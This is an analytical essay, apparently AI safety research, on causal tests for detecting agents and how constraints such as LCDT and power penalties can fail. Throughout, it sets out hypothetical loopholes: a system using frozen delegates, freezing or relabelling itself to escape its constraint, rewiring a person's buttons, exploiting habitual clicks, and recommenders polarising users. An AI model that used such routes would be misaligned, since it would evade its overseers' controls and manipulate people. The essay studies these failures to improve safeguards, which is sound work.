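If the ice gets slightly worse, the mouse gets less cheese but makes the same choice. An experimenter who tried only that change might mistake the mouse for a clockwork toy. Moving the cheese reverses the mouse's choice, and so does making the ice so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, but doing both restores the original choice.

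The mouse also has to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it on the ice repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier rounds. The mouse has a chance to adapt if the experimenter moves the cheese in every round, but not if the experimenter waits until it has settled into a habit and then moves the cheese in a single round. In the second case, its failure to adapt isn't evidence of whether it is an agent.

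### Arrows between mechanisms

An ordinary causal model of this world has an arrow from the mouse's choice, D, to its position, X, and another from X to the cheese it gets, U. These arrows are the same whether or not the mouse adapts. Kenton and colleagues therefore use a mechanised causal graph, which adds a second node for each variable. This node, called the variable's mechanism, represents how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Changes to the mechanisms of X and U can change the policy, so both have arrows into the mechanism of D.

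Some of these arrows reveal what the agent is after. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything further along. The agent then cares about W for its own sake.
2. V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything further along. V was then responding because of what it could bring about.

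The arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal because the cheese has no further effects to remove. A mouse whose choice didn't affect its position would have no reason to adapt. The arrow from the ice to the policy isn't terminal, because the mouse would stop caring how slippery the floor was if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese.

One algorithm finds the arrows by taking two variables at a time, holding all the others fixed, and checking whether changing one of the pair changes the other. It then repeats the experiments on mechanisms with the later effects removed, to find which arrows are terminal. A second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow goes into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow comes out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

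The mouse's graph has six nodes, so the algorithm has 30 ordered pairs to check. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, and for each pair the algorithm may have to try many settings of the other nodes.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions, roughly as follows:

1. Each agent's decisions affect its own utility, and separate agents have separate utilities.
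2. Every agent responds optimally to any change in the mechanisms.
3. An agent breaks ties between equally good policies in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms.
5. The experimenter can make any variable respond to its causes in any way.

The fourth assumption, that only an agent's decision adapts in this way, nearly assumes the answer. The proof needs it to rule out false positives. With weaker assumptions, the algorithms still find a decision if the graph includes something the agent cares about enough and the experimenter can make relevant changes that the agent can respond to. However, they may also label other things as decisions.

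For a severed system, the dangerous mistake is failing to identify an agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a case that breaks the first assumption, in which two agents affect each other's payoffs. Customers order a cheap or an expensive dish before the cook starts work. The cook's care affects how much they enjoy it, and their orders determine the cook's commission. Tonight's care can't change tonight's orders, so the algorithms label the cook's care an ordinary variable. A real cook would take care to protect their reputation, but the graph doesn't allow for that kind of strategy. An LCDT agent using this graph would keep its link to the cook, and could plan to influence the cook.

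In another case, a person and a robot assistant share one utility, and the algorithms assign all their decisions to a single agent. This doesn't affect LCDT, which cuts links to the system's own later decisions as well as to other people's. It would be more of a problem for a penalty on power, because the person's power might then count as the robot's.

### Thermostats and trained policies

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room is cold. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. So the thermostat and the process that made it are together an agent.

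Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The training process counts as an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and generally isn't an agent on its own.

This result is odd for safety purposes, because freezing a policy that can play chess or write software removes none of those abilities. The test is meant to detect a reason behind the behaviour, and for a thermostat or a frozen policy, much of that reason lies in the process that made it.

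### Freezing a delegate

In the door example, the LCDT agent could build a delegate that opened the door 99% of the time, but valued it at 0.02 because it was labeled an agent. Suppose freezing the delegate lowers the payoff by another 0.05. The delegate opens the door exactly as before, but it no longer passes the test for agents. The LCDT agent now predicts it accurately and values it at 0.74, above the 0.56 for the mechanical device.

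The system would still have to get the delegate trained. If its model represents training as a separate step, that step is an agent's decision, and LCDT cuts the arrow into it. The system then plans as if starting the training run had no effect on the resulting policy, and the plan is worth 0.22 − 0.25 = −0.03. If somebody else trained and froze a policy last year, no path from the system's choice runs through that training, because it has already happened. A severed system would therefore do better to look for a ready-made policy than to train one. It could also train its own if its model treated training as a routine calculation with no agent in it.

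A frozen delegate fails if conditions change in a way its training didn't cover. Suppose somebody might replace the door handle with one the delegate can't use. Only the person could then open the door, which has a probability of 0.22 in the system's planning model, so the frozen delegate would be worth 0.22 − 0.25 = −0.03. If the mechanical device works with either handle and keeps its value of 0.56, the frozen delegate remains the better choice until the chance of a new handle reaches about 23%, so the loophole is largest for tasks in predictable surroundings.

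Like the loudspeaker, a frozen delegate doesn't restore the system's influence over people, provided those people are labelled as agents. The test works best on people. Kenton and colleagues expect it to classify them reliably, because people usually change what they do when told that their actions have new consequences.

But they also remark that humans can be "manipulable like tools" in some contexts. For example, someone who clicks "accept" on every dialog box without reading it would keep clicking, at least for a while, if the button started doing something else. A short experiment on that click would find no adaptation, and a severed system could then plan on producing the click. This gap is worrying because a lot of manipulation works through habits.

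### Freezing oneself

The same problem arises with an LCDT system's own later choices. As long as those choices count as decisions, LCDT cuts the causal arrows into them, so the system has no reason to rewrite itself. If its policy is frozen, the choices fail the test and LCDT does not cut the arrows. A frozen system can still plan, as a chess program does when it runs the same fixed calculation on each new position, and its plans could now rely on controlling its own later behaviour.

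Whether a system would freeze itself to get this benefit depends on when it assigns the labels. Suppose, again with invented figures, that finishing a job tomorrow is worth 1 and the system's prior probability of finishing is 0.5. Today it can give up 0.1 to replace itself with a frozen policy that is certain to finish.

If the system labels the agents first and keeps the labels fixed, tomorrow's choice counts as a decision whatever the system does today. Freezing is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and doing nothing is worth 0.5, so the system does nothing. If it relabels the agents for each option, freezing means there is no decision tomorrow, and is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The system then gains by changing its own classification, which is deliberate evasion in the sense used earlier.

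Defenders of LCDT describe the fixed order, so their version gives the system no reason to freeze itself. But fixed labels go out of date, because developers commonly freeze a model when they finish training it, and by this test that changes what its labels should be. If the system relabelled its surroundings afterwards, it would no longer label its own later outputs as an agent's, even though it had done nothing to cause the change. If it kept the old labels, it could miss that a frozen delegate had started learning again.

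### Counting the maker

The obvious fix is to test everything together with the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues say the relevant notion of agency often includes this process when the purpose is to detect goal-directed behaviour.

An example in their appendix applies this to an ordinary object. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines a thermometer, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. If the graph includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision, because it would have been a different thermometer if temperature were measured on another scale. Kenton and colleagues don't consider this unreasonable, since somebody did decide what kind of thermometer to make.

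Designers could therefore include the maker as a separate node or as part of the object. The two methods affect a severed system quite differently.

| What the system wants to use | Test the object alone | Give the maker its own node | Fold the maker into the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| A delegate it has trained and frozen | Not cut | Cut at the training | Cut |
| A frozen policy that already exists | Not cut | Not cut | Cut |
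| A door motor from a shop | Not cut | Not cut | Cut |

Giving the maker its own node stops the system from planning on a delegate it trains itself, but not on a ready-made one. Treating the maker as part of what it made classifies both delegates as agents, but it does the same to the motor, the loudspeaker and every other designed object. In the door example, labelling the device an agent lowered its value to −0.18, and the system did nothing. If makers were included this way, the system would have the same problem with almost anything in a house.

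All living things would count as agents too. Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton and colleagues, asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution just as a thermostat reflects its designers' decision. Even Armstrong's boulder would be an agent if the robot had pushed it, because the robot would have pushed it another way if the buttons had been elsewhere.

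Everitt is interested in a narrower class, "proper agents", which adapt by themselves and don't just inherit their agency from whatever made them. Humans qualify because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again. This narrower definition would exclude the motor and the thermostat, but also the frozen delegate.

A test that measures how quickly a system adapts might work better. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. They suggest testing for adaptation at different timescales. A rule could then count as an agent anything that adapts within, say, a week. This would include people and exclude thermostats, but it would also exclude a delegate that retrained once a fortnight.

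### A frozen policy that still adapts

Kenton and colleagues say only that a frozen policy "in general" won't be an agent, and an example in their appendix suggests an exception. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms, using earlier payouts to guide its choices, so its policy in the second round depends on the payout in the first. When Kenton and colleagues merge the rounds into one graph, the payout's mechanism has a terminal arrow into the algorithm's policy, so the algorithm counts as an agent.

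But a bandit algorithm updates only its record of past winnings, never its code. A neural network with frozen weights could keep a similar record in its memory. If somebody moved the cheese from the right to the left, a frozen mouse that always went right would keep going right, but a frozen mouse with the rule "switch sides after three failures in a row" would soon start going left. Over many rounds, the second mouse responds to where the cheese is, even though neither mouse has been retrained.

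The answer then depends on what the experimenter treats as one round. If a round is a single move and memory carries over to the next, the second mouse can pass. If a round is a whole episode and memory is wiped at the end, the mouse starts each round with the same rule and fails.

This matters for language models because a frozen one can still adapt when told about a change. If told that the heater now cools the room, it can switch the heater off in cold weather without retraining. MacDermott and colleagues place language models on the highest of Dennett's four levels of adaptation, learning from others, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition, worded to cover systems that would adapt "if they were aware" of the change.

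There is also some experimental evidence of adaptation within an episode. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model, in tasks whose causal rule changes partway through. Software around the model detects observations that contradict the current hypothesis about the rule. In every episode where the agent adapted successfully, the detector went off first. Depending on the dataset, between 90.5% and 100% of its alarms led to success. In the rest, the agent misidentified the new rule or ran out of steps. An agent like this could keep adapting after its developers stopped training the model, as long as the detector kept running.

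This narrows the loophole but doesn't close it. The most useful delegates in an unpredictable world would tend to pass the test even when frozen, but a system could still choose a delegate without memory for any job that didn't need memory.

In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov argues that treating policies as fixed within a single interaction is a dangerous simplification. A reflective agent can change its policy after one event, and other agents may count on this when they plan. His objection seems right for people and capable language models, so an experimenter who waits for a policy to settle may miss some important adaptation.

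Whether the prompt changes the model's policy also depends on what the graph includes. If the graph has a node for the message about the heater, the model follows one unchanging rule, which is to read the message and act accordingly, so its policy hasn't adapted. If the graph leaves the message out, the same behaviour looks like a change of policy. Carey's criticism is about this kind of choice. He thinks the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that it isn't a full procedure for identifying agents in a physical system, because it doesn't settle what counts as a policy. Everitt replied that repeated rounds, as in the bandit example, give a natural way to make the division. That helps with the bandit, but somebody still has to decide what a round is and whether the message belongs in the graph.

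### Which variables go in the graph

Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on the choice of variables. In their simplest example, X affects Y, Y affects Z and no mechanism responds to any other, so the algorithms correctly find no agents. But if a graph omits a decision and includes the variables it directly affects, the algorithms label those variables as decisions, as happened with the thermometer. If the graph omits a utility, they label that utility's causes as utilities.

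"Discovering Agents" advises modellers to choose variables and mechanisms that they can clearly measure and set. It also warns that the level of detail may affect whether its algorithms find agents at all. Zachary Kenton, the paper's lead author, later said he expected a change in the level of detail to preserve the presence of agency, but not the number of agents or which variables count as decisions. He had no results on this. Even if he is right, this would be little help to LCDT, which requires knowing exactly which arrows to cut.

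*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the same point more generally, arguing that whether a system is an agent always depends on commitments such as where an observer draws its boundary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a matter of perspective, not an objective feature of the system. The dependence is harmless when researchers choose sensible variables and say what they are. But a learned model's variables are shaped by training, which may reward accurate prediction without rewarding variables that represent each person as a whole.

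The system's actions can also change the labels without any change of variables. MacDermott and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because he wants green grass. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a graph containing only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden. Similarly, the LCDT agent could rewire the person's two buttons so that they no longer affect anything the person cares about, but still affect something the agent cares about. Nothing in the graph would then give the person a reason to press one button or the other, so no terminal arrow would lead into their policy and the press would lose its decision label. A system that recomputed the labels for each option could then plan on both rewiring the buttons and influencing the press.

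## Influence carried by a component that is not labelled an agent

A diagram that labels every person correctly can still miss influence that the designers wanted to exclude if an ordinary part of the system, such as its reward signal, already carries that influence. Kenton and colleagues give a content recommender and a common reinforcement learning design as examples.

### A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks

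Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. No arrow then leads from the user's later opinion to the reward, so by the path criterion, the recommender has no incentive to control that opinion.

The diagram doesn't show where the predictions come from. Companies commonly train click predictors on records of past users, who had also been reading recommendations.

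Take the click rates from the first recommender example: 40% for apolitical posts, and for political posts 30% from calm users and 60% from agitated ones. This time, users become agitated only after seeing several political posts. If agitated users account for 80% of the recorded views of political posts, the records show a click rate of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. (These figures are invented, like the others in this section.) The influence then reaches the recommender in four steps:

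1. Earlier recommendations agitated many users.
2. Those users clicked on more political posts, and the company recorded the clicks.
3. The designers trained the predictor on these records, so it predicts 54% for a political post and 40% for an apolitical one.
4. The recommender maximises predicted clicks, so it shows political posts to new users, who become agitated in turn.

If political posts had never agitated anyone, the records would show 30% and the recommender would choose apolitical posts. Its policy therefore depends on how people change when they read its recommendations. This dependence appears as a path in a mechanised causal graph, which also shows how each variable's behaviour responds to the others. The path runs from how opinions respond to posts, through how the reward depends on posts, to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system can be influencing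 people in a goal-directed way.

The recommender gains nothing when a particular user becomes agitated. It would predict the same 54% for somebody who never gets agitated, and show them the same post. Everitt and colleagues' theorem still holds for the diagram as drawn. But the designers wanted to avoid using polarising posts to win clicks, and their recommender shows polarising posts because such posts won clicks before. As with the thermostat, the process that produced the behaviour explains much of it.

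A constraint that severs influence wouldn't help. If an LCDT recommender's model represents the user's decision as a decision node, LCDT cuts the arrow into that node. But the path from the post to the predicted clicks doesn't pass through the user, so the 54% doesn't change and the recommender still shows political posts. The predictor functions as an unlabelled tool, although nobody built it to get around a rule.

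Retraining can make the problem worse. The prediction for political posts passes 40% once agitated users account for more than a third of the recorded views. Above that point, the recommender agitates more users, and their clicks raise the next prediction towards 60%.

The process that selects recommenders can also carry influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that could improve its results by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. A short-sighted learning algorithm may hide this incentive from the recommender. But if an outer training loop periodically replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, it can favour those that happen to drive such users away. Krueger and colleagues add that a system may still fail to pursue an incentive, for example because the behaviour is too hard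 to learn.

### Which version of the proposal survives

Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They say the predictor must estimate whether the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts, and suggest training it on posts offered individually. In the example, a predictor trained only on each user's first post gives 30% for political posts, so the recommender chooses apolitical ones. This version avoids the problem Kenton and colleagues describe, but they object that the same diagram also fits the unsafe version.

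*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same idea, suggests showing each user only one post or using a predictor that assumes posts don't affect each other. The assumption isn't enough by itself. A predictor that gives every political post the same 54% makes that assumption, but its training data still includes the agitation.

Using only first posts is safer but wastes data. If a typical user reads 50 posts, the designers can use only one. This method also fails if a political post agitates people before they decide whether to click on it, as in the recommender example at the start. The click rate is then 60% even on the first post. The designers would need to know how somebody who stayed calm would respond to a political post, but their records include nobody who stayed calm after seeing one.

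### Path-specific objectives

Path-specific objectives are meant to supply that missing figure. Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into a delicate part, such as the user's opinions, and everything else. To score a possible action, the designers:

1. choose a default action and a policy for the system's later actions;
2. estimate what the delicate part would be like after the default action;
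3. simulate the action they want to score, with the delicate part held at that estimate;
4. use the reward from this simulation as the action's score.

If the default is an apolitical post, the estimated user state is calm. The simulation keeps the user calm while showing a political post, which gives a click rate of 30%. The recommender therefore prefers the apolitical post. The estimate must not depend on anything the action affects, or the incentive returns.

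Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the estimate. The designers can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or hold that part fixed. They interpret Everitt and colleagues' proposal as the third approach, with a frozen model of the user's preferences. In their recommender simulation, all three reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, though the default policy, which chose articles at random, did slightly better. None added more than 15% to training time.

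| How the designers estimate clicks | Political post | Apolitical post | Recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all past views | 0.54 | 0.40 | Political |
| From each user's first post | 0.30 | 0.40 | Apolitical |
| With the user's opinion held at calm | 0.30 | 0.40 | Apolitical |

This method requires the designers to specify which variables are delicate, and it protects only those. Unlike LCDT, it doesn't need a rule that recognises agents, so it can protect a user's opinion even in a model that describes the user as nerves and muscles, as long as the designers can find the opinion in that model.

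The method is hard to apply outside a simulation. Designers can't work out what the score should be from experiments alone, except for effects within a single time step. For other effects, they need further assumptions about how the world works. They also need to observe the delicate part, at least to some extent. In the example, the records would have to show which users were agitated, and companies can't easily observe people's beliefs.

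It also matters which opinion the designers hold fixed. If they use the user's current opinion and the news has already agitated the user, the simulation gives a 60% click rate for political posts and the recommender shows them. The same flexibility lets Farquhar and colleagues' ice-cream agent take the short path after an accident has cleared it. A model of the user's original opinions would still represent them as calm.

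Even a correct path-specific score removes only the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues say the result is safe only if side effects on that part are unlikely to be harmful, a property they call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not under random fumbling. Designers can't easily prove that a system is stable, though one bad example is enough to disprove it.

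Farquhar and colleagues credit *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) with identifying a related problem. If the delicate part is statistically related to the reward, a system may systematically influence the delicate part without any incentive to do so. For example, the posts that a user finds most interesting now may also be the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender that ignored every change in opinion would still choose those posts.

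### An actor and its critic

Kenton and colleagues' other example is a reinforcement learning design called actor-critic, which splits a learner into two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring. The actor chooses an action and learns to prefer actions the critic scores highly.

In their one-step version, the critic produces a list of scores, Q, and the actor chooses an action, A. The action changes the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R. The actor's goal is a high score for its chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's goal is accuracy, which they write as

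W = −(R − Y)².

Suppose opening a valve gives a reward of 1 and leaving it closed gives 0.3. The critic learns these scores, and the actor opens the valve. If somebody changes the pipes in a way that swaps the rewards, the critic learns the new scores and the actor starts leaving the valve closed. The learner as a whole is trying to get the reward by controlling the valve.

Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with noticing in 2019 that a reasonable diagram can miss this. The actor follows the critic's scores, so a modeller might draw the actor as an ordinary variable and the critic as the only agent. The only path from the critic's scores to its goal then runs through Y. The state and the reward aren't on that path, so by the criterion the system has no incentive to influence either.

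This is a fair description of the critic alone. If its score is exactly right, W is 0 whether the reward is 1 or 0.3, so the critic gains nothing from an open valve. The diagram is wrong because it has no arrow from the scores to the action. During training, changing how the critic scores actions changes the actor's policy.

The test for agents finds this dependence and labels both parts as agents with different goals. The system is then no longer wrongly cleared, but the path criterion can't assess it, because the criterion covers only diagrams with a single decision. A modeller who applied it to each part separately would clear both. The actor can change the state, but its goal is the critic's score, which the state doesn't affect within the round. The critic's goal is only to predict the reward.

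Merging the parts into one agent gives the expected answer, that the agent has an incentive to control both the state and the reward. The action it chooses changes the state, and the state determines the reward.

| Parts drawn as agents | Path from decision to goal | Verdict on state and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critic only | Q → Y → W | No incentive to control them |
| Actor and critic separately | A → Y, and Q → Y → W | Criterion doesn't apply |
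| Actor and critic as one agent | A → S → R | Incentive to control both |

The less detailed diagram is more useful here, but drawing it requires knowing which parts to merge. Kenton and colleagues call for a definition of incentives that works for several agents and captures the combined influence of the actor and critic.

The missing label would also affect a severed system that shares an environment with this learner. If the system's model labels only the critic, the system can't plan on changing the critic's scores. But it could intercept them and send the actor different ones, because no labelled decision lies on that path. Labelling the actor as well would remove the benefit of intercepting the scores.

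### When to trust an incentive diagram

Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive diagrams can be trusted only if decisions are the only variables whose workings change in response to changes elsewhere in the diagram. In a mechanised causal graph, this means that only the mechanisms of decisions may have incoming arrows. The recommender breaks this condition because a change in how people react to posts changes how its reward depends on posts. The actor-critic diagram breaks it when the actor is drawn as an ordinary variable, because the actor's policy responds to the critic.

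Researchers often assume that mechanisms are independent, and this is often reasonable. For example, average temperatures differ between countries, but altitude affects temperature in the same way everywhere. The assumption is much less safe for a trained component, because the purpose of training is to make one part of a system respond to regularities in another. Designers who use a learned reward should therefore check how they obtained it before relying on the diagram.

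A missing path is therefore good evidence that an instrumental goal is absent only if the modeller has also checked the mechanisms. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, treat the criterion as a way to establish the "categorical absence" of such a goal. Kenton and colleagues list that paper among the applications whose reliability is in doubt.

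The condition can also fail in harmless cases. When designers use a default policy to estimate the user's opinion, a change in how people react to posts changes the estimate and may change the recommender's policy, so this case also contains the path that worried Kenton and colleagues. But the estimate doesn't depend on the post being scored, so the recommender isn't rewarded for agitating the user. When the condition fails, the path is worth examining, but the failure doesn't prove that the system is manipulating anyone.

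No one seems to have published a version of the criterion for several agents yet. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) studies several strategic agents, but it takes them as given and examines what taxes or subsidies a planner should set. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites the 2021 criteria as a way to identify a system's existing incentives. Its own method is to add an incentive and measure whether behaviour changes, which is closer to Kenton and colleagues' experiments than to reading a diagram.

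Researchers also still use the single-decision version. *MONA* (2025) presents a learner that optimises each action for immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The paper's main theorem uses Everitt and colleagues' criterion to show that this learner has an incentive to control the immediate state and rewards but not later states and rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them.

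The theorem is sound for that diagram, but the source of the approval matters, just as the source of the predicted clicks does. If developers trained an approval model on how earlier plans turned out, plans that succeeded by manipulating people might earn more approval. The learner could then favour such plans even though the diagram has no path from its action through the later states to its reward. An overseer who judged each plan independently and recognised the manipulation could withhold approval.

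## Whether any rule for classifying agents can withstand a system that gains from its mistakes

In each case so far, the system did better by using something the constraint did not cover.

| Case | What the designers cut or penalised | What the system uses instead | What the rule gets wrong or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed door | Influence on the person beside it | A motor, or a more capable machine with no label | How capable an unlabelled thing can be |
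| Person described as nerves and muscles | Influence on that person | The same person under another description | The decision, which has no node |
| Two buttons | Influence on which one the person presses | New wiring behind them | What the choice leads to |
| Simulation of HCH | Influence on the simulated people | A statistical predictor of their answers | A copy of an agent's behaviour |
| Robot on a grid | The robot's own power to reach the red button | A second robot that wouldn't obey it | Power that something separate holds |
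| Frozen delegate | Influence on other agents | A trained policy that has stopped learning | Ability without adaptation |
| Recommender | The incentive to change a user's opinion | A click predictor trained on users whose opinions had already changed | Where the predictor's figures come from |

Even a perfect classification rule would not rule out the door motor or the rewired buttons. The motor and the wires aren't agents, so the system gains there from the limits of the constraint. In the other cases, it gains from a label or boundary that the designers could have chosen differently.

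A system that treats itself as unable to influence agents can gain by using things that don't count as agents, while one penalized for having power can gain by handing power to something separate. The LCDT agent at the door did best with a delegate that the rule failed to classify as an agent, and Armstrong's robot did best with a delegate that wouldn't take its orders.

Designers could apply both constraints at once. The system would then gain nothing from a delegate classified as an agent, and would be penalized for the power of any tool it steers. Neither constraint would cover helpers that are too simple to be classified as agents and that the system doesn't steer, such as Armstrong's boulder or a machine that rolls ten steps east and stops. Using both constraints would probably make the system's helpers cruder, but it would also combine the drawbacks of both.

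### Lists and human judgement

The simplest rule is a list of agents that the designers write by hand. It rarely labels something an agent by mistake, because somebody considered each entry, and the system can't change the list by acting differently. But the list omits any agent the designers didn't think of and everything the system builds later. The second omission matters more, because LCDT rewards building things.

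Designers could reverse the default and treat everything as an agent unless it appears on a list of approved tools. Few loopholes would then remain apart from unexpected uses of the approved tools. But an LCDT agent couldn't plan on using anything new, however harmless.

A learned version of the human concept of agency would cover new cases without a list. It would mistake other things for agents much as people do when they see intentions in storms and in cars that won't start. It would probably miss agents that don't look like agents. A model trained on human judgements of people, animals and familiar machines may rely partly on cues such as faces, speech and movement, and a delegate that runs a warehouse from a grey box has none of these.

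### The shorter description

Another approach compares two descriptions of a system's behaviour, one mechanical and one in terms of a goal, and calls the system an agent if the second is shorter. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a probability. Let M_d be the probability that mechanical descriptions assign to the behaviour, and M_g the probability that goal descriptions assign to it. If the observer starts out undecided, then

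P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A mechanical description predicts the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. A goal description specifies which balloon the triangle is heading for and how often it makes a mistake. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the goal descriptions as under the mechanical ones. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was over a hundred million times as likely under the mechanical descriptions as under the goal ones.

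Under this rule, freezing an agent no longer changes its classification. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well by only reacting to each position. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but its goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state, so the rule still counts it as an agent after its training ends. The rule also gives a person and a perfect copy of that person the same label, as Collman's copying argument requires of any test of behaviour.

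Kenton and colleagues object that a very simple policy is already too short to compress. The formulas support this objection. If each balloon lies in a different direction and the triangle makes one move, both kinds of description assign that move a probability of 1/4, so the triangle has exactly an even chance of being an agent. A delegate that makes a single important choice would be just as hard to classify. Kenton and colleagues also note that the rule depends only on what a system actually does, so it may label the rock that happens to fit a pipe as an agent.

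The label also depends on what the observer assumes. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. An observer who allows for changes of goal would be almost certain that the triangle was an agent, while one who assumes a single goal would be almost certain that it was a device. A delegate with a goal the observer hasn't thought of might also look like a device. A delegate might also disguise itself by adding aimless movement. If the evidence from separate stretches simply added up, 25 steps of running in circles would more than cancel out a direct trip to a balloon.

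A more flexible observer has a different problem. If mechanical descriptions can include any program, one of them can contain an interpreter that turns goals into behaviour, so the mechanical description of an agent is at most a fixed amount longer than the goal description. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by assigning lower probability to descriptions that need a lot of computing time. But this penalty doesn't count the planning behind goal descriptions, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose assigning lower probability to long goals as well. Somebody therefore has to set the balance between misses and false alarms by hand.

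### Adaptation and descent

Kenton and colleagues' own test for adaptation can detect an agent that makes only one choice, because even a simple policy may change when its consequences do, but it misses the frozen Go network. Designers could use both tests and classify as an agent anything that either one detects. They would still miss a frozen delegate that makes a single choice, and they would get the false positives of both tests. Those would include every designed object if the designers count an object's maker as part of it.

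A rule based on descent counts anything the system makes as part of the system, regardless of how it behaves. This would discourage the system from making delegates under either family of constraint. An LCDT agent would treat a delegate's actions like its own later decisions, so the value of the frozen door-opener would fall from 0.74 to −0.03. Under a power penalty, the maker of the independent robot beside the red button would receive a penalty of 0.47 instead of zero.

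The rule produces severe false alarms because it also applies to the door motor, a handwritten note and every other useful thing the system makes. It doesn't cover anything the system finds, buys or borrows, including a ready-made delegate.

Designers also have to define "makes". If it covers only what the system assembles directly, the system can have an existing machine do the assembly. If it covers everything that would have been different had the system done nothing, it includes people who respond to the system's actions. For a power penalty, designers would still have to decide what the thing could have done, which was the difficulty with the boulder.

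### Why average accuracy isn't enough

Suppose a rule labels 99% of possible delegates correctly and misses 1%. A system that considers 500 independent designs will come across at least one that the rule misses with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993.

If the missed designs score higher, as the door-opening delegate did, the system will choose one of them. An engineer who tested the rule on randomly chosen designs would measure 99% accuracy, but the rule would almost always be wrong about the design the system picked.

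| Share of designs the rule misses | Chance of a miss among 20 designs | Among 500 | Among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% | 63% |

To keep the chance at 5% for a search over a million designs, the rule could miss only about one design in 20 million.

Real designs aren't independent, which can make a miss less likely. If the 500 designs are variations on 20 basic types, and the rule labels every variation on a type the same way, the chance of a miss falls to 18%. A missed design also has to be worth using. In the door example, it had to beat the mechanical device, which was worth 0.56. If only one missed design in ten could do that, the chance that the system finds a useful one would be 39%, even if all 500 designs were independent.

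A planner that learns from earlier attempts will need fewer of them than a random search to find an agent that the rule fails to label as one. If a design's score rises whenever a small change makes the agent label less likely, the planner can work towards such a miss step by step, even when misses are very rare.

Combining several rules helps if they fail on different designs. Three independent rules that each miss 10% of designs would together miss 0.1%. But the failures of real rules probably overlap, since a simple frozen delegate is hard to classify by either compression or adaptation.

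### What the impossibility arguments show

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can decide exactly which programs behave in a given way. It applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. If being an agent is such a property, no rule can label every program correctly.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes an agent that runs an arbitrary program P and does something catastrophic only if P finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether the agent will misbehave could also tell whether P ever finishes, and no procedure can do that for every program. The same argument applies to agency, because a machine could idle while it runs P and start behaving like an agent only if P finishes.

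Neither argument rules out a cautious rule, which can be simple to apply if designers accept that it will label some non-agents as agents. For example, they could label every program an agent unless it is on an approved list, or unless it finishes within a thousand steps on every permitted input. The machine containing P would then usually be labeled an agent, perhaps unnecessarily, but an LCDT agent gains nothing from that mistake.

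A delegate escapes a power penalty if it counts as separate from the system, so a cautious rule would count doubtful cases as part of the system. Designers who use both a power penalty and a limit on influencing agents would need a different default for each.

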